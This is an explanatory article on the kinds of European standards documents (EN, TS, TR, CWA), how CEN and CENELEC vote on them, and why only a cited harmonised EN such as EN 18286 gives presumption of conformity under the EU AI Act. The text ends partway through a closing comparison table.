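# EN, TS, TR and CWA: European standards documents and their legal weight under the EU AI Act

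## Who makes European standards, and what does the AI Act need them for?

European standards are voluntary technical documents that give companies, buyers and inspectors a common basis for designing, testing and managing products. For artificial intelligence, two private associations write most of them: CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization. Their AI work matters more than usual because the European Union's AI Act, a law of 2024, places broad duties on companies that develop certain AI systems and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. CEN and CENELEC publish several kinds of document, of which four matter here:

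- EN (European Standard): a document with requirements, which every national member of CEN and CENELEC must adopt.
- TS (Technical Specification): a document with requirements, which may coexist with conflicting national standards.
- TR (Technical Report): a document that gives information and sets no requirements.
- CWA (Workshop Agreement): an agreement among the participants of an open workshop, made outside the technical committees.

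Only an EN can give its user a legal presumption under the Act, which means that authorities presume a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Most ENs don't give this presumption, because the European Commission, the EU's executive, must first request the standard and then publish its reference in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. EN 18286:2026, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to have its reference published there, on 14 October 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation.

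### What a standard is

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), which governs European standardisation, defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised standardisation body has adopted for repeated or continuous application, and "with which compliance is not compulsory". CEN-CENELEC's *European Standardization* confirms that nobody is legally obliged to apply an EN.

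The AI Act's duties bind the companies they cover, but a developer can comply without following any standard. It then has to work out for itself what the law requires and be ready to defend its answer to an authority. Harmonised standards are those that the Commission has requested in support of EU product law. *Recital 121*, the Act's explanatory text on standards, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes them as "a means" for developers to demonstrate conformity, and other means remain open.

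The term "technical specification" has two meanings. In the 2012 regulation, it covers any document that prescribes technical requirements for a product, process, service or system, so every EN is a technical specification. CEN and CENELEC use "Technical Specification", with capitals, for the TS, a separate type of document with less force than an EN. The AI Act uses the regulation's meaning when it defines "common specifications", the rules that the Commission may adopt itself when suitable standards are missing, as a set of technical specifications. This definition does not refer to the TS.

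### CEN, CENELEC and their national members

CEN and CENELEC are separate private non-profit organisations, according to CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC*. They are not EU agencies, but the EU officially recognises both, along with a third body, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). Companies can take part in ETSI directly, whereas CEN and CENELEC work through national representation. Their members are 43 standards bodies and committees in 34 countries, including every EU state. There are more members than countries because some countries have one body for general standards and another for electrotechnical ones.

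A company, university or charity that wants a say in a CEN or CENELEC standard therefore starts in its own country. Each interested national body forms a "mirror committee", a national group that follows the work of one European committee. Enterprises, consumers, public authorities and NGOs can all take part in their own language, according to *How are standards drafted* by SBS, an association that represents small firms in standardisation. The mirror committee works out a national position. It also sends experts to the European committees and working groups, as Austrian Standards' *European Standards (EN standards)* notes. Germany's mirror committee for AI is at DIN, the German standards body. Luxembourg's gives its members access to both the European and the international work on AI, according to ILNAS's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

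At European level, a technical committee is responsible for a subject, and working groups of individual experts write the first drafts. According to the training slides in CEN-CENELEC's *Understanding the CEN Standardization process* (2026), each member may send up to three delegates to a technical committee, and only the national delegations vote. The Commission, the international standards bodies and the European organisations for consumers, trade unions and small firms can attend as observers. If a subject involves both general and electrotechnical standards, CEN and CENELEC can set up a joint committee, with one common delegation per country, to avoid doing the work twice.

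CEN and CENELEC established Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021 to draft AI standards, and the Danish standards body runs its secretariat. The European Commission has registered several EU officials with the committee as "European Counsellors". They attend plenary and working-group meetings to check that drafts are consistent with the AI Act, but they do not write the text.

Under a 2022 amendment to the standardisation regulation, only representatives of the national standards bodies may decide whether to accept a Commission request, whether to open the work items needed to fulfil it, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting documents. Observers can take part in JTC 21's discussions but have no vote on the outcome.

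How open the system is in practice depends a good deal on the country. ETUC (2023), the European Trade Union Confederation, found that the conditions for union access to national bodies and their mirror committees vary across CEN's 34 members. ETUC has an interest in the matter, but the finding is unsurprising because each country sets its own terms. European organisations can partly make up for this. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). JTC 21 also has a task group on inclusiveness, which publishes a newsletter with ETUC's help. Concern about the process remains, and on 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency in the development of AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around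 development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### What the statute leaves to standards

EU legislators have long set product requirements in general terms and left the technical detail to standards bodies. CEN and CENELEC publish around 30% of their ENs in response to a Commission request, many of them in support of a specific law.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). High-risk systems are those in one of the Act's listed sensitive uses or in certain regulated products. Their instructions for use must declare their accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them. The article doesn't set any numerical thresholds or specify which metrics or tests to use.

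Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, one of the listed uses, and finds that its results match experienced recruiters' judgments 91% of the time. The company cannot tell from Article 15 whether that level is appropriate, or whether agreement with recruiters is the right thing to measure, given that recruiters make mistakes and have biases. Perhaps it should count good applicants the software rejects separately from weak ones it lets through. Perhaps a high average should not excuse a poor result for older applicants. The size and age of the test sample also matter, and Article 15 has no rule on either.

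The other two parts of the article raise similar problems. A high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults. Its developer must, where appropriate, take measures against attacks such as data poisoning (tampering with the training data) and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make the model err). A tester would still need to know which attacks to try, how much effort to put into them, and how many must succeed for the system to fail the test.

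A standard can fill these gaps with definitions, a procedure for choosing metrics, minimum conditions for tests and a list of records to keep. It does not have to set a single pass mark, and probably could not for a requirement that covers both exam grading and border control. The legislators recognized part of this difficulty, since Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

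People disagree about whether this is a good way to make law. In its favour, experts who know the technology write the technical rules, and a committee can revise a standard without reopening the statute. But deciding how many wrongly rejected applicants are acceptable is only partly a technical matter, and this arrangement gives delegates to private associations a large part in that decision. Recital 121 partly addresses this concern. It calls for a balanced representation of interests in standards work and provides for common specifications as an exceptional fallback where, among other cases, harmonised standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights.

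### Which duties, and from when

The standards mainly serve "providers", the Act's word for those who develop an AI system, or have one developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name. The duties in question are in Articles 9 to 15 and Article 17. The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, nine of which correspond to these articles:

| Article | Duty of the provider of a high-risk system | Subjects in the Commission's request |
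|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management system | Risk management |
| 10 | Data and data governance | Governance and quality of datasets |
| 11 | Technical documentation | No separate subject |
| 12 | Record-keeping | Logging |
| 13 | Transparency and information for deployers (the organisations that use the system) | Transparency and information for users |
| 14 | Human oversight | Human oversight |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Accuracy; robustness; cybersecurity |
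| 17 | Quality management system | Quality management, including monitoring after sale |

The tenth subject is conformity assessment, the procedure for checking a system against the requirements. The request does not cover general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet asked for standards on them.

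None of the duties in the table applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, in part because the standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the EU laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The Omnibus exempted machinery from the direct application of these duties and requires the Commission to add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery law by 2 August 2028.

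### How to read a reference code

Every document has a reference code, and most of what a reader needs at first glance is in its prefix.

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| prEN 18286 | A draft EN ("FprEN" marks the final draft, ready for the last vote) |
| EN 18286:2026 | A finished European Standard, in the edition of 2026 |
| EN ISO/IEC, then a number | An international standard that CEN and CENELEC have adopted as an EN |
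| CEN/CLC/TS, then a number | A joint Technical Specification ("CLC" stands for CENELEC) |
| CEN/CLC/TR, then a number | A joint Technical Report |
| CWA, then a number | A Workshop Agreement |

National standards bodies add their own letters to the front of a European standard's code, so one document can look like several. The European cover page of the draft of EN 18286 is dated October 2025. DIN (2026) sold it in Germany as the draft standard "DIN EN 18286", in a March 2026 edition priced from €149.80. SIST (2026), the Slovenian body, issued the same draft as "oSIST prEN 18286:2026", although the German title refers to "prEN 18286:2025". The year in a national draft's code can evidently be the year of the national edition, so the number is a safer guide than the year when comparing drafts.

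BSI, the British standards body, publishes the finished EN 18286 as *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026). Britain is outside the EU, but BSI has remained a member of CEN, so an EN written for the AI Act has become a national standard in a country where the Act is not law. Committee codes can look like document numbers. For example, "CEN/CLC/JTC 21/WG 2" is the working group responsible for EN 18286.

An EN's code does not show whether the standard has any legal effect. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced on 30 July 2026 that CEN and CENELEC had published EN 18286:2026. The code stayed the same after the Commission's publication in October. Readers have to check the Official Journal to find out whether an EN counts under the Act.

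### International standards and European ones

Much of the world's standards work on AI happens in ISO and IEC, the global counterparts of CEN and CENELEC, particularly in their joint subcommittee SC 42. CEN cooperates with ISO under the Vienna Agreement, and CENELEC cooperates with IEC under the Frankfurt Agreement. JTC 21 can adopt an ISO/IEC document as it stands, adapt it, or write a "homegrown" European text. The rules make the first option easier. A new project in a joint committee normally needs at least five national members to commit to the work, but this requirement doesn't apply when the committee adopts an existing ISO/IEC standard as an EN without changes.

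An ISO/IEC document has no European status until CEN and CENELEC adopt it, however widely companies use it. Until then, CEN and CENELEC members have no duty to publish it as a national standard. It also cannot be a harmonised standard, because the 2012 regulation defines a harmonised standard as a type of European standard.

The Commission says that European standards are preferably based on international ones, except where those do not fit the AI Act. Its example is ISO/IEC 42001:2023, on AI management systems. The Commission considers that standard useful for setting up such a system, but says its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that Article 17 requires. It therefore asked for a new standard on quality management systems, which became EN 18286. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 may well have done useful preparation, but the certificate does not establish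 that it meets Article 17.

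## How do an EN, a TS, a TR and a CWA differ?

The national members of CEN and CENELEC vote on every EN, TS and TR, while a CWA needs only the agreement of its workshop's participants. CEN and CENELEC call TRs "informative" and ENs and TSs "normative", because a user must meet the requirements of an EN or TS to claim compliance with it. Of the four, only an EN obliges national bodies to withdraw their own conflicting standards.

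Most of the rules are in CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026). The regulations also cover Guides, which give advice on standardisation itself, and CENELEC's Harmonization Documents, which require members to withdraw conflicting national standards but not to adopt an identical text.

### How an EN comes about

A national body, a technical committee, the Commission or a European partner organisation can propose a new EN. If the members accept the project, a working group writes the first draft. CEN-CENELEC gives committees 68 weeks to divide between the first draft and the revision after public comment. A committee that falls behind before the public comment stage can change its target dates once and ask for another 39 weeks.

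The draft takes about 13 weeks to edit and translate. During the 12-week Enquiry that follows, the public can comment on the draft and the national members vote on it. The committee must decide what to do about each comment. If the vote is positive and the committee accepts no technical changes, it can decide by simple majority to skip the Formal Vote and publish. If the consultant who checks drafts of harmonised standards has given a negative assessment, CEN requires the committee to resolve it before skipping the Formal Vote.

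In other cases the committee normally prepares a final text for the Formal Vote. It can also hold a second Enquiry, but not a third. At the Formal Vote, members can approve, reject or abstain, but cannot attach conditions. Nobody may change the technical content afterwards, except in rare cases to avoid publishing a deficient standard. The Technical Board, on which every member has a seat, then ratifies the standard by noting the approval, and sets the dates for national adoption.

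The January 2026 rules allow eight weeks for the Formal Vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process* plans to cut this to four weeks in the last quarter of 2026. From the first quarter of 2027, standards are due to be published straight after a positive Enquiry by default, with a Formal Vote only where the committee has made technical changes. (CEN and CENELEC had already agreed a fast track for some AI standards in October 2025.) Under the new default, a member with doubts about a draft will have more reason to vote no at Enquiry, since it may not get a second vote. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* already advises members to vote yes at that stage only if the draft would be acceptable without their own technical comments.

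### What counts as consensus

CEN and CENELEC describe their standards as the product of consensus. CEN defines this as general agreement, with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The process must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus is a weaker condition than unanimity, which means that there are no negative votes.

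The committee's chair judges whether consensus exists before a draft goes to Enquiry or Formal Vote. The chair has a good deal of discretion, because the definition of consensus doesn't specify how long opposition must last to be "sustained" or which interests are important. Consumer groups and trade unions have no vote, but the chair should still consider their objections. If the committee cannot reach consensus, a majority of its national members can send the draft forward, as long as the committee records the opposition. An EN can therefore be published despite continued objections from a country or a consumer organisation.

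### When a majority of countries is not enough

To approve an EN, CEN requires 55% of the votes cast, and the members in favour must represent at least 65% of the population of all the countries that voted. Abstentions count towards neither figure. CENELEC instead requires a simple majority and 71% of the weighted votes, with fixed weights ranging from 3 for Malta to 29 for Germany. In a joint committee such as JTC 21, each project follows the rules of whichever organisation leads it.

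Suppose all 34 CEN members vote on a draft, and only Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands oppose it. The draft has 30 of the 34 votes, or 88%. But the four opposing countries have 229.0 million of the 628.3 million people in CEN's 2026 voting table. The other 30 countries have 63.6% of the population, just below the threshold, so the draft fails this count.

CEN also counts the votes of the 29 members from the EU, Iceland and Norway separately. For an ordinary EN, this second count can only rescue a draft that failed the first. For an EN that the Commission has requested, the second count carries more weight than the first. The difference shows if the Dutch member changes its vote:

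| Members voting against | Population in favour, all 34 countries | Population in favour, the 29 countries | Ordinary EN | EN requested by the Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy, Netherlands | 63.6% | 49.8% | Rejected | Rejected |
| Germany, France, Italy | 66.4% | 53.7% | Approved | Pending |

Under CEN's *Voting policy*, "pending" means that the committee discusses the result and advises the Technical Board. If the Board cannot reach consensus, the 29 members decide by weighted vote. Türkiye and the United Kingdom, which together have about 155 million people, can therefore help an ordinary standard reach the population threshold, but they cannot get a requested one adopted if the EU's largest countries oppose it.

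Large countries cannot approve a standard by themselves either. The seven most populous members have about 72% of the population but only 7 of the 34 votes.

### What an EN requires of national bodies

Once an EN is available, members normally have six months to give it the status of a national standard. They can publish the text or announce that they endorse it. They may translate it, but they cannot change its technical content or restrict its application. For example, if an EN lets users choose between two test methods, a national body cannot remove one of them. Members must also withdraw any national standard that has the same scope and conflicting requirements.

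If an EN passes only when the votes of the 29 are counted alone, the other members have to adopt it only if they voted for it. A member can ask for an "A-deviation", a recorded departure from the EN, if the EN conflicts with a national law that the member has no power to change.

The members' obligations begin well before publication. Under the standstill rule, they agree not to do anything that could prejudice the planned harmonisation, and in particular not to publish a competing national standard. Standstill normally starts when the project is adopted and lasts until the EN is withdrawn. While JTC 21 was drafting EN 18286, DIN could not have published a German standard on the same subject without the Technical Board's permission. It could still have worked on AI subjects for which no EN was in force or in preparation, because standstill applies to individual projects, not whole fields.

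During standstill, a member may still publish a national standard that it had already approved, if it does so within three months of the start. It may also adopt an ISO or IEC standard unchanged where no EN exists yet, after notifying the Technical Board. In both cases, the member must implement the EN when it appears. Standstill binds only CEN and CENELEC members, so companies may still publish their own specifications.

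### How long an EN takes and how long it lasts

Average drafting times for ENs, in CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity*, were as follows in 2024:

| Origin of the text | Ordinary EN | Harmonised EN |
|---|---|---|
| Written in Europe | 2.6 years | 3.1 years |
| Based on ISO or IEC work | 2.7 years | 4.4 years |

These figures exclude the time the Commission needs to prepare a request and to cite the finished standard. CEN and CENELEC attribute the longer drafting times of harmonised standards mainly to the additional checks on them. The checks probably add time, but a comparison of averages can't show how much, because standards written to support a law may also deal with more contested subjects, which would slow them down too. CEN and CENELEC were responding to criticism in the European Parliament that standards take too long, so they had a reason to emphasise the part of the delay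 that they don't control.

An EN has no fixed expiry date. The responsible committee must review it at least every five years and then confirm, revise or withdraw it. An EN that adopts an ISO or IEC document follows that organisation's review instead.

### Technical Specification (TS)

A TS is meant for subjects on which an EN is not yet possible but may be later, perhaps because the technology is still changing or the members do not agree enough. As with an EN, a technical committee is responsible for the draft, and the national members approve it by weighted vote, with the same thresholds.

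A TS lacks an EN's separate public Enquiry and most of its national obligations. Members consult interested parties in their own countries during a single 12-week vote. They must announce an approved TS and make it available, but they can keep national standards that conflict with it. No standstill applies unless the Technical Board specifically imposes one.

By default, CEN's *Technical Specifications (TS)* allows 52 weeks before the draft is due for its vote. Translation normally takes another eight weeks and the vote twelve, so a TS that keeps to schedule takes around a year and a half, including editing and publication. Committees can ask for nine extra months.

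Two TSs on the same subject may compete. For example, one group of experts might want to test an image-recognition system with deliberately manipulated pictures, while another prefers pictures degraded by fog or poor lighting. A committee could publish both methods as separate TSs and see which proves more useful. CEN gives this kind of trial as a reason for allowing competing TSs. The committee can later turn the preferred solution into an EN.

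The committee must review a TS at least every three years. It can convert the TS into an EN, revise it, withdraw it, or confirm it for another three years with a justification. It can confirm a TS any number of times. A TS may not conflict with an EN, and if a later EN creates a conflict, CEN and CENELEC must withdraw the TS.

A committee can also publish a draft EN as a TS if the draft had too little support at Enquiry, or if the committee could not agree in time to send it to Formal Vote. The draft still has to win the weighted vote on a TS. A country that opposed the EN because it would have had to withdraw its own standard can accept the same text as a TS, since it can then keep that standard. If the country objected that the requirements are technically wrong, publishing them as a TS does not help much, although separate TSs for alternative methods might.

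### Technical Report (TR)

A TR contains material that isn't suitable for an EN or a TS, such as the results of a survey of members, an account of other organisations' work or a description of the state of the art. Technical committees normally produce TRs, and the members approve them by a simple majority of those voting, with each country's vote counting equally. In the earlier example, with only Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands opposed, a TR would pass by 30 votes to 4.

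The lower threshold makes sense because a TR imposes no obligation at national level, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Types of Deliverables*, and doesn't trigger standstill. A committee can fall back on a TR when a draft EN or TS fails, as CEN's *Technical Reports* notes, but the resulting document then provides information rather than requirements.

The default schedule for a TR is again 52 weeks before the vote and 12 weeks for the vote itself. There is no translation period, so a TR should take somewhat less time than a TS. A TR has no fixed lifetime, and CEN and CENELEC recommend regular reviews but do not require them, so an old TR on a fast-moving subject such as AI may be out of date but not withdrawn.

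### Workshop Agreement (CWA)

The workshop that writes a CWA is temporary. Anyone with an interest can join without belonging to a national delegation, including people from outside Europe. A national member of CEN or CENELEC provides the secretariat.

Under the CEN procedure, a CWA starts with a project plan. Technical committees working on related subjects have 30 days to comment, and if one of them objects, the Technical Board decides whether the workshop can go ahead. The Board also decides on any CWA that deals with management systems, a common subject in AI standardisation. CEN and CENELEC announce the workshop at least 30 days before its first meeting, where the people who want to proceed approve the plan. The registered participants then write the text and agree on the final version. They hold a public comment period only if the plan provides for one, and the national members do not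 vote on the result.

Developing a CWA usually takes 10 to 12 months. The speed is useful for research projects, which often have to deliver results before their funding ends, but the agreement is narrower. A CWA may have the support of most firms in a market or of only a single research consortium. The prefix is the same in both cases, so readers should check the foreword, which may list the participants.

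A CWA can contain requirements, guidance or computer code, and the rules do not class it as either normative or informative. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and/or CENELEC Workshop Agreements* (2024) bars CWAs from covering safety, meaning the prevention of harm or injury from causes such as accidents, foreseeable misuse or defective design. It permits security as a subject if the workshop carries out a risk analysis. A workshop could therefore write a CWA on protecting an AI-controlled machine from hackers, but not one on preventing the machine from injuring its operator. The guide also says that a CWA is not designed to support the requirements of EU legislation.

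National bodies announce a CWA but don't have to adopt it or withdraw anything, and no standstill applies. CWAs may compete with each other but may not conflict with an EN. A CWA is valid for three years and can be confirmed for three more. After six years the Technical Board must decide whether to withdraw it, even if the workshop has revised it. A committee can convert it into a TS or an EN at any point, through the normal procedure for that type of document.

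### The four types compared

| | EN | TS | TR | CWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts it | Technical committee and its working group | Technical committee and its working group | Technical committee and its working group | Workshop participants |
| Who approves it | National members | National members | National members | Workshop participants |
| How they decide | Weighted vote at Enquiry and, unless skipped, Formal Vote | One weighted vote | Simple majority | Agreement among participants |
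| Does it set requirements? | Yes | Yes | No | It can |
| What national bodies must do | Adopt it unchanged and withdraw conflicting standards | Announce it and make it available | Nothing | Announce it |
| Standstill | Yes | Only if the Technical Board decides so | No | No |
| Usual time | 2.6 to 4.4 years of drafting (2024 averages) | About 1.5 years on the default schedule | Somewhat less than a TS | 10 to 12 months |
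| Review and lifetime | Review within 5 years, no fixed end | Review within 3 years, no fixed end | Review recommended, no fixed end | 3 years, renewable once |
| Conflict with an EN | Not allowed | Not allowed | No specific rule | Not allowed |

The documents in this table differ on two separate scales, which are how broad the agreement behind them is and whether they set requirements. Ranking them from the EN at the top to the CWA at the bottom works for conflicts with an EN, since both a TS and a CWA have to give way to it, but it works less well for other comparisons.

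A TR has the support of a majority of the national members who voted, but a company cannot comply with it. A CWA may contain detailed requirements even if only a few organisations support it. Neither simply ranks above the other. A hospital buying diagnostic software may find a CWA more useful if it wants test conditions to put in the contract and trusts the people who wrote the CWA. A TR is the better place to look for an overview of existing test methods that national standards bodies have accepted.

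## Why does only a harmonised EN give presumption of conformity under the AI Act?

Article 40(1) of the AI Act attaches the presumption of conformity to harmonised standards whose references the Commission has published in the Official Journal, a step called citation. The 2012 standardisation regulation defines a harmonised standard as a kind of European Standard (EN). A TS, TR or CWA therefore cannot give the presumption, even if it describes the same method as a cited EN.

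### The four conditions

Article 2 of the 2012 regulation separates "European standards" from "European standardisation deliverables", which are the other technical specifications that CEN, CENELEC and ETSI adopt. A TS belongs to the second class. TRs and CWAs belong there less clearly, since a TR prescribes nothing and the national members do not vote on a CWA, but neither is a European standard. A harmonised standard is a European standard that one of the three bodies has adopted at the Commission's request to help apply EU harmonisation law.

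Together with Article 40(1), this definition produces four conditions:

1. The document is an EN.
2. The Commission requested it.
3. The Commission has assessed it and found that it satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover.
4. The Commission has published its reference in the Official Journal.

Each condition excludes some documents that meet the others. The Commission can request a TS as well as an EN, but a requested TS is still not a harmonised standard. An EN that a committee writes on its own initiative fails the second condition, even if it fits the Act well. The Commission can refuse to cite a requested EN, or cite it with restrictions. A member state or the European Parliament can object to a harmonised standard, and the Commission may then withdraw the citation.

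A citation refers to a particular edition. If CEN and CENELEC revise EN 18286, the new edition will need a citation of its own.

Sources use the word "harmonised" inconsistently. In July 2026 CEN-CENELEC called EN 18286 the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, while its catalogue entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), listed it as "Not Harmonized". CEN-CENELEC was using the legal definition, which does not mention citation by the Commission. In the catalogue entry, the word apparently means "cited". The word on a product page therefore does not show whether the Commission has cited the standard.

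### Why the law singles out ENs

Lawmakers have more reason to trust an EN than the other documents. An EN has gone through a public Enquiry and a vote of the national members, and it replaces conflicting national standards, so a company can use the same text in every EU country. If a TS gave the presumption, a company could follow it and still face a conflicting national standard in one of its markets. If a CWA gave it, a few companies could set the requirements for their own products.

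These reasons are good but not conclusive, because the Commission could in principle assess a TS as carefully as an EN. The Act also lets the Commission write common specifications that give a presumption without a vote by the standards bodies, so broad agreement among those bodies is evidently not essential if a public authority takes responsibility for the text.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that it could interpret a cited harmonised standard because such a standard forms part of EU law. The builder of a Dublin youth centre had sued its supplier after pyrite in the crushed stone made floors and ceilings crack, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU court about the harmonised standard for that kind of stone. Although a private body had written the standard, the Court emphasised that the Commission had initiated, managed and monitored the work,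 and that the standard's legal effects depended on citation.

The Court also limited those effects by holding that an Irish court did not have to apply the presumption when deciding whether the stone was fit for sale under a contract. The same limit is likely to apply if a customer sues an AI provider over a faulty system, since compliance with a cited standard mainly helps with regulators.

*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) concerned a request by two non-profit organisations for free copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused, mainly to protect the standards bodies' copyright and commercial interests. The Court annulled the refusal. It found an overriding public interest in letting people read the standards, because they were part of EU law and had legal effects. The same reasoning should apply to EN 18286 now that the Commission has cited it,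 although CEN's members sell copies. It also makes it easier to understand why the European Ombudsman asked for more transparency in AI standards work, which produces texts with legal effects.

### How EN 18286 became a cited standard

EN 18286 sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, which is the set of policies, procedures and records that a company uses to keep its products compliant. These are the main dates:

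| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | Enquiry opened |
| 11 June 2026 | Formal Vote closed |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard |
| 30 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC announced its publication |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission's citation appeared in the Official Journal |

The Enquiry date comes from Longterm Wiki, and the dates of adoption and citation come from Digital Policy Alert. The Commission made the citation through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. It announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

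CEN and CENELEC could have skipped the Formal Vote under the fast track they had agreed for AI standards. CEN's catalogue entry records that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, so they seem to have held one anyway. The path from Enquiry to citation took just under a year.

For about three months after its adoption, EN 18286 was a European Standard but gave no presumption of conformity, because it had not yet been cited. A provider that set up its quality management system in August 2026 would have had no presumption at the time. The standard covering that system was cited in October, with no change to the system itself.

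### What Annex ZA covers

A harmonised standard has an annex, usually called Annex ZA, that maps its clauses to the articles of the law. Readers need it because Article 40(1) gives a presumption of conformity only "to the extent" that a standard covers the legal requirements. Annex ZA of EN 18286 lists Article 17(1) and the first sentence of Article 11(1).

Article 17(1) requires providers to have a documented quality management system and names thirteen aspects that it must include. The headings of the October 2025 draft follow many of them closely:

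| Aspect named in Article 17(1) | Clause of the draft standard |
|---|---|
| Strategy for regulatory compliance | 4.4 Strategy for regulatory compliance |
| Testing and validation procedures | 8.4 Verification and validation |
| Data management | 8.5 Data management |
| Monitoring after sale | 9.4 Post-market monitoring |
| Reporting of serious incidents | 9.5 Reporting serious incidents |
| Resources | 7.1 Resources |
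| Accountability of management and staff | 5.3 Roles, responsibility, and authorities |

The first sentence of Article 11(1) requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The rest of that paragraph, which covers what the documentation must contain, is not on the list.

Annex ZA also leaves out Articles 9, 10 and 12 to 15, which contain most of the technical requirements for the AI system itself, although EN 18286 deals with some of the same subjects. For example, its clause on data management requires a company that ranks job applicants to have procedures for collecting and checking its data. Following these procedures does not create a presumption that the data meet Article 10. The company could follow them and still train its software on records that under-represent older applicants.

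The draft of EN 18286 has no normative references, so a company can comply with it without complying with any other standard. A certificate for EN 18286 therefore doesn't show that the company has followed a standard on risk management or accuracy. An informative annex explains how the draft relates to the other harmonised standards.

### Does the presumption reach Article 17?

Article 40(1) gives a presumption of conformity with the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III of the Act, which contains Articles 8 to 15, but Article 17 is in Section 3. If Article 40(1) is read literally, EN 18286 gives a presumption only for the first sentence of Article 11(1).

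This narrow reading has some support. The European Commission's standardisation request for the AI Act includes quality management, but describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. Article 40(1) applies the presumption to AI systems and models, whereas a quality management system belongs to a company.

The Digital Omnibus of July 2026, however, suggests that a standard can give a presumption of conformity for the obligations in Section 3. It did not change Article 40(1), but it added a paragraph to Article 40(2) that requires the Commission to request further standards work. That work must make it easier to comply with the AI Act and other EU product laws together, and the new paragraph refers to a "presumption of conformity with the requirements or obligations" in Sections 2 and 3. The Omnibus's explanatory text also refers to cited standards that give a presumption for the Act's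 "requirements or obligations". The Commission also cited EN 18286 with an Annex ZA that names Article 17(1), which is in Section 3.

Authorities will probably follow the wider reading, which includes Article 17(1), because otherwise the first citation under the Act would have almost no effect. But the added paragraph is about requests for future documents, and the legislators didn't correct Article 40(1) when they had the opportunity. A court is unlikely to settle the matter before December 2027, when Article 17 begins to apply. Until then, a cautious provider can keep a short record of how its system meets each of the thirteen aspects of Article 17(1), which would still be useful if the narrow reading prevailed.

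Under the new paragraph in Article 40(2), the Commission must request "standardisation deliverables", including harmonised standards where appropriate. It could therefore ask for a TS that combines the AI Act's requirements with those for medical devices. That TS would be useful as a guide, but any presumption of conformity would still have to come from cited harmonised standards. The Omnibus's explanatory text indicates that the new documents should build on those standards.

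### What the presumption is worth

According to the European Commission, the presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity. Suppose the Commission had cited an EN on accuracy and the recruitment software company had followed it. The company would show that it chose its metrics and ran its tests as the standard requires. An authority that disagreed would have to show that the company had not followed the standard, or that the system fails Article 15 anyway. Without the standard, the company would have to justify its choice of metrics itself.

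The authority can still investigate. Under Article 79, it can find that a system breaks the Act because of shortcomings in the harmonised standard. Article 82 lets it order measures against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

Under Article 43(1), a provider of a high-risk biometric system, such as face recognition software, can also choose to assess its own system if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. If it has not, or has applied a standard only in part, it must use a notified body, an independent organisation that governments have authorised to assess products. The standards must cover the requirements of Section 2, so EN 18286 alone does not give a biometric provider this choice.

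For the other uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, providers assess their own systems whether or not they follow a standard. The presumption makes their claim of compliance easier to defend but does not change the assessment procedure.

Article 43(3), which the Omnibus rewrote, covers AI in products regulated by other EU laws. The manufacturer follows the assessment procedure in the law for its product, with the AI Act's requirements added. Some of these laws let a manufacturer do without a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. A manufacturer of a product with high-risk AI can use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of Section 2. Under the amended text, the presence of high-risk AI does not by itself require an outside assessment. If a system falls under both a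 product law and Annex III, the provider follows the procedure in the product law.

The Omnibus also allows notified bodies under those product laws to assess high-risk AI if they already meet certain conditions on competence and independence. They have to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. These transitional rules should make a shortage of assessors less likely, but a manufacturer without a full set of cited standards will still need to find a notified body.

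The Omnibus's explanatory text would let machinery makers rely on standards cited under the AI Act for a presumption of conformity with the EU's machinery law, until that law has its own AI standards.

### One company, five documents

Suppose five documents describe the same method for testing the accuracy of recruitment software, and a company gets the same results whichever one it follows.

| Document | Does it give a presumption? | What the company has to show |
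|---|---|---|
| Cited EN | Yes, for the requirements it covers | That it followed the standard |
| Uncited EN | No | That it followed the method, and that the method satisfies Article 15 |
| TS | No | The same, and perhaps why it did not choose a competing TS |
| TR | No | The same, with its own criteria for passing the test, since a TR sets none |
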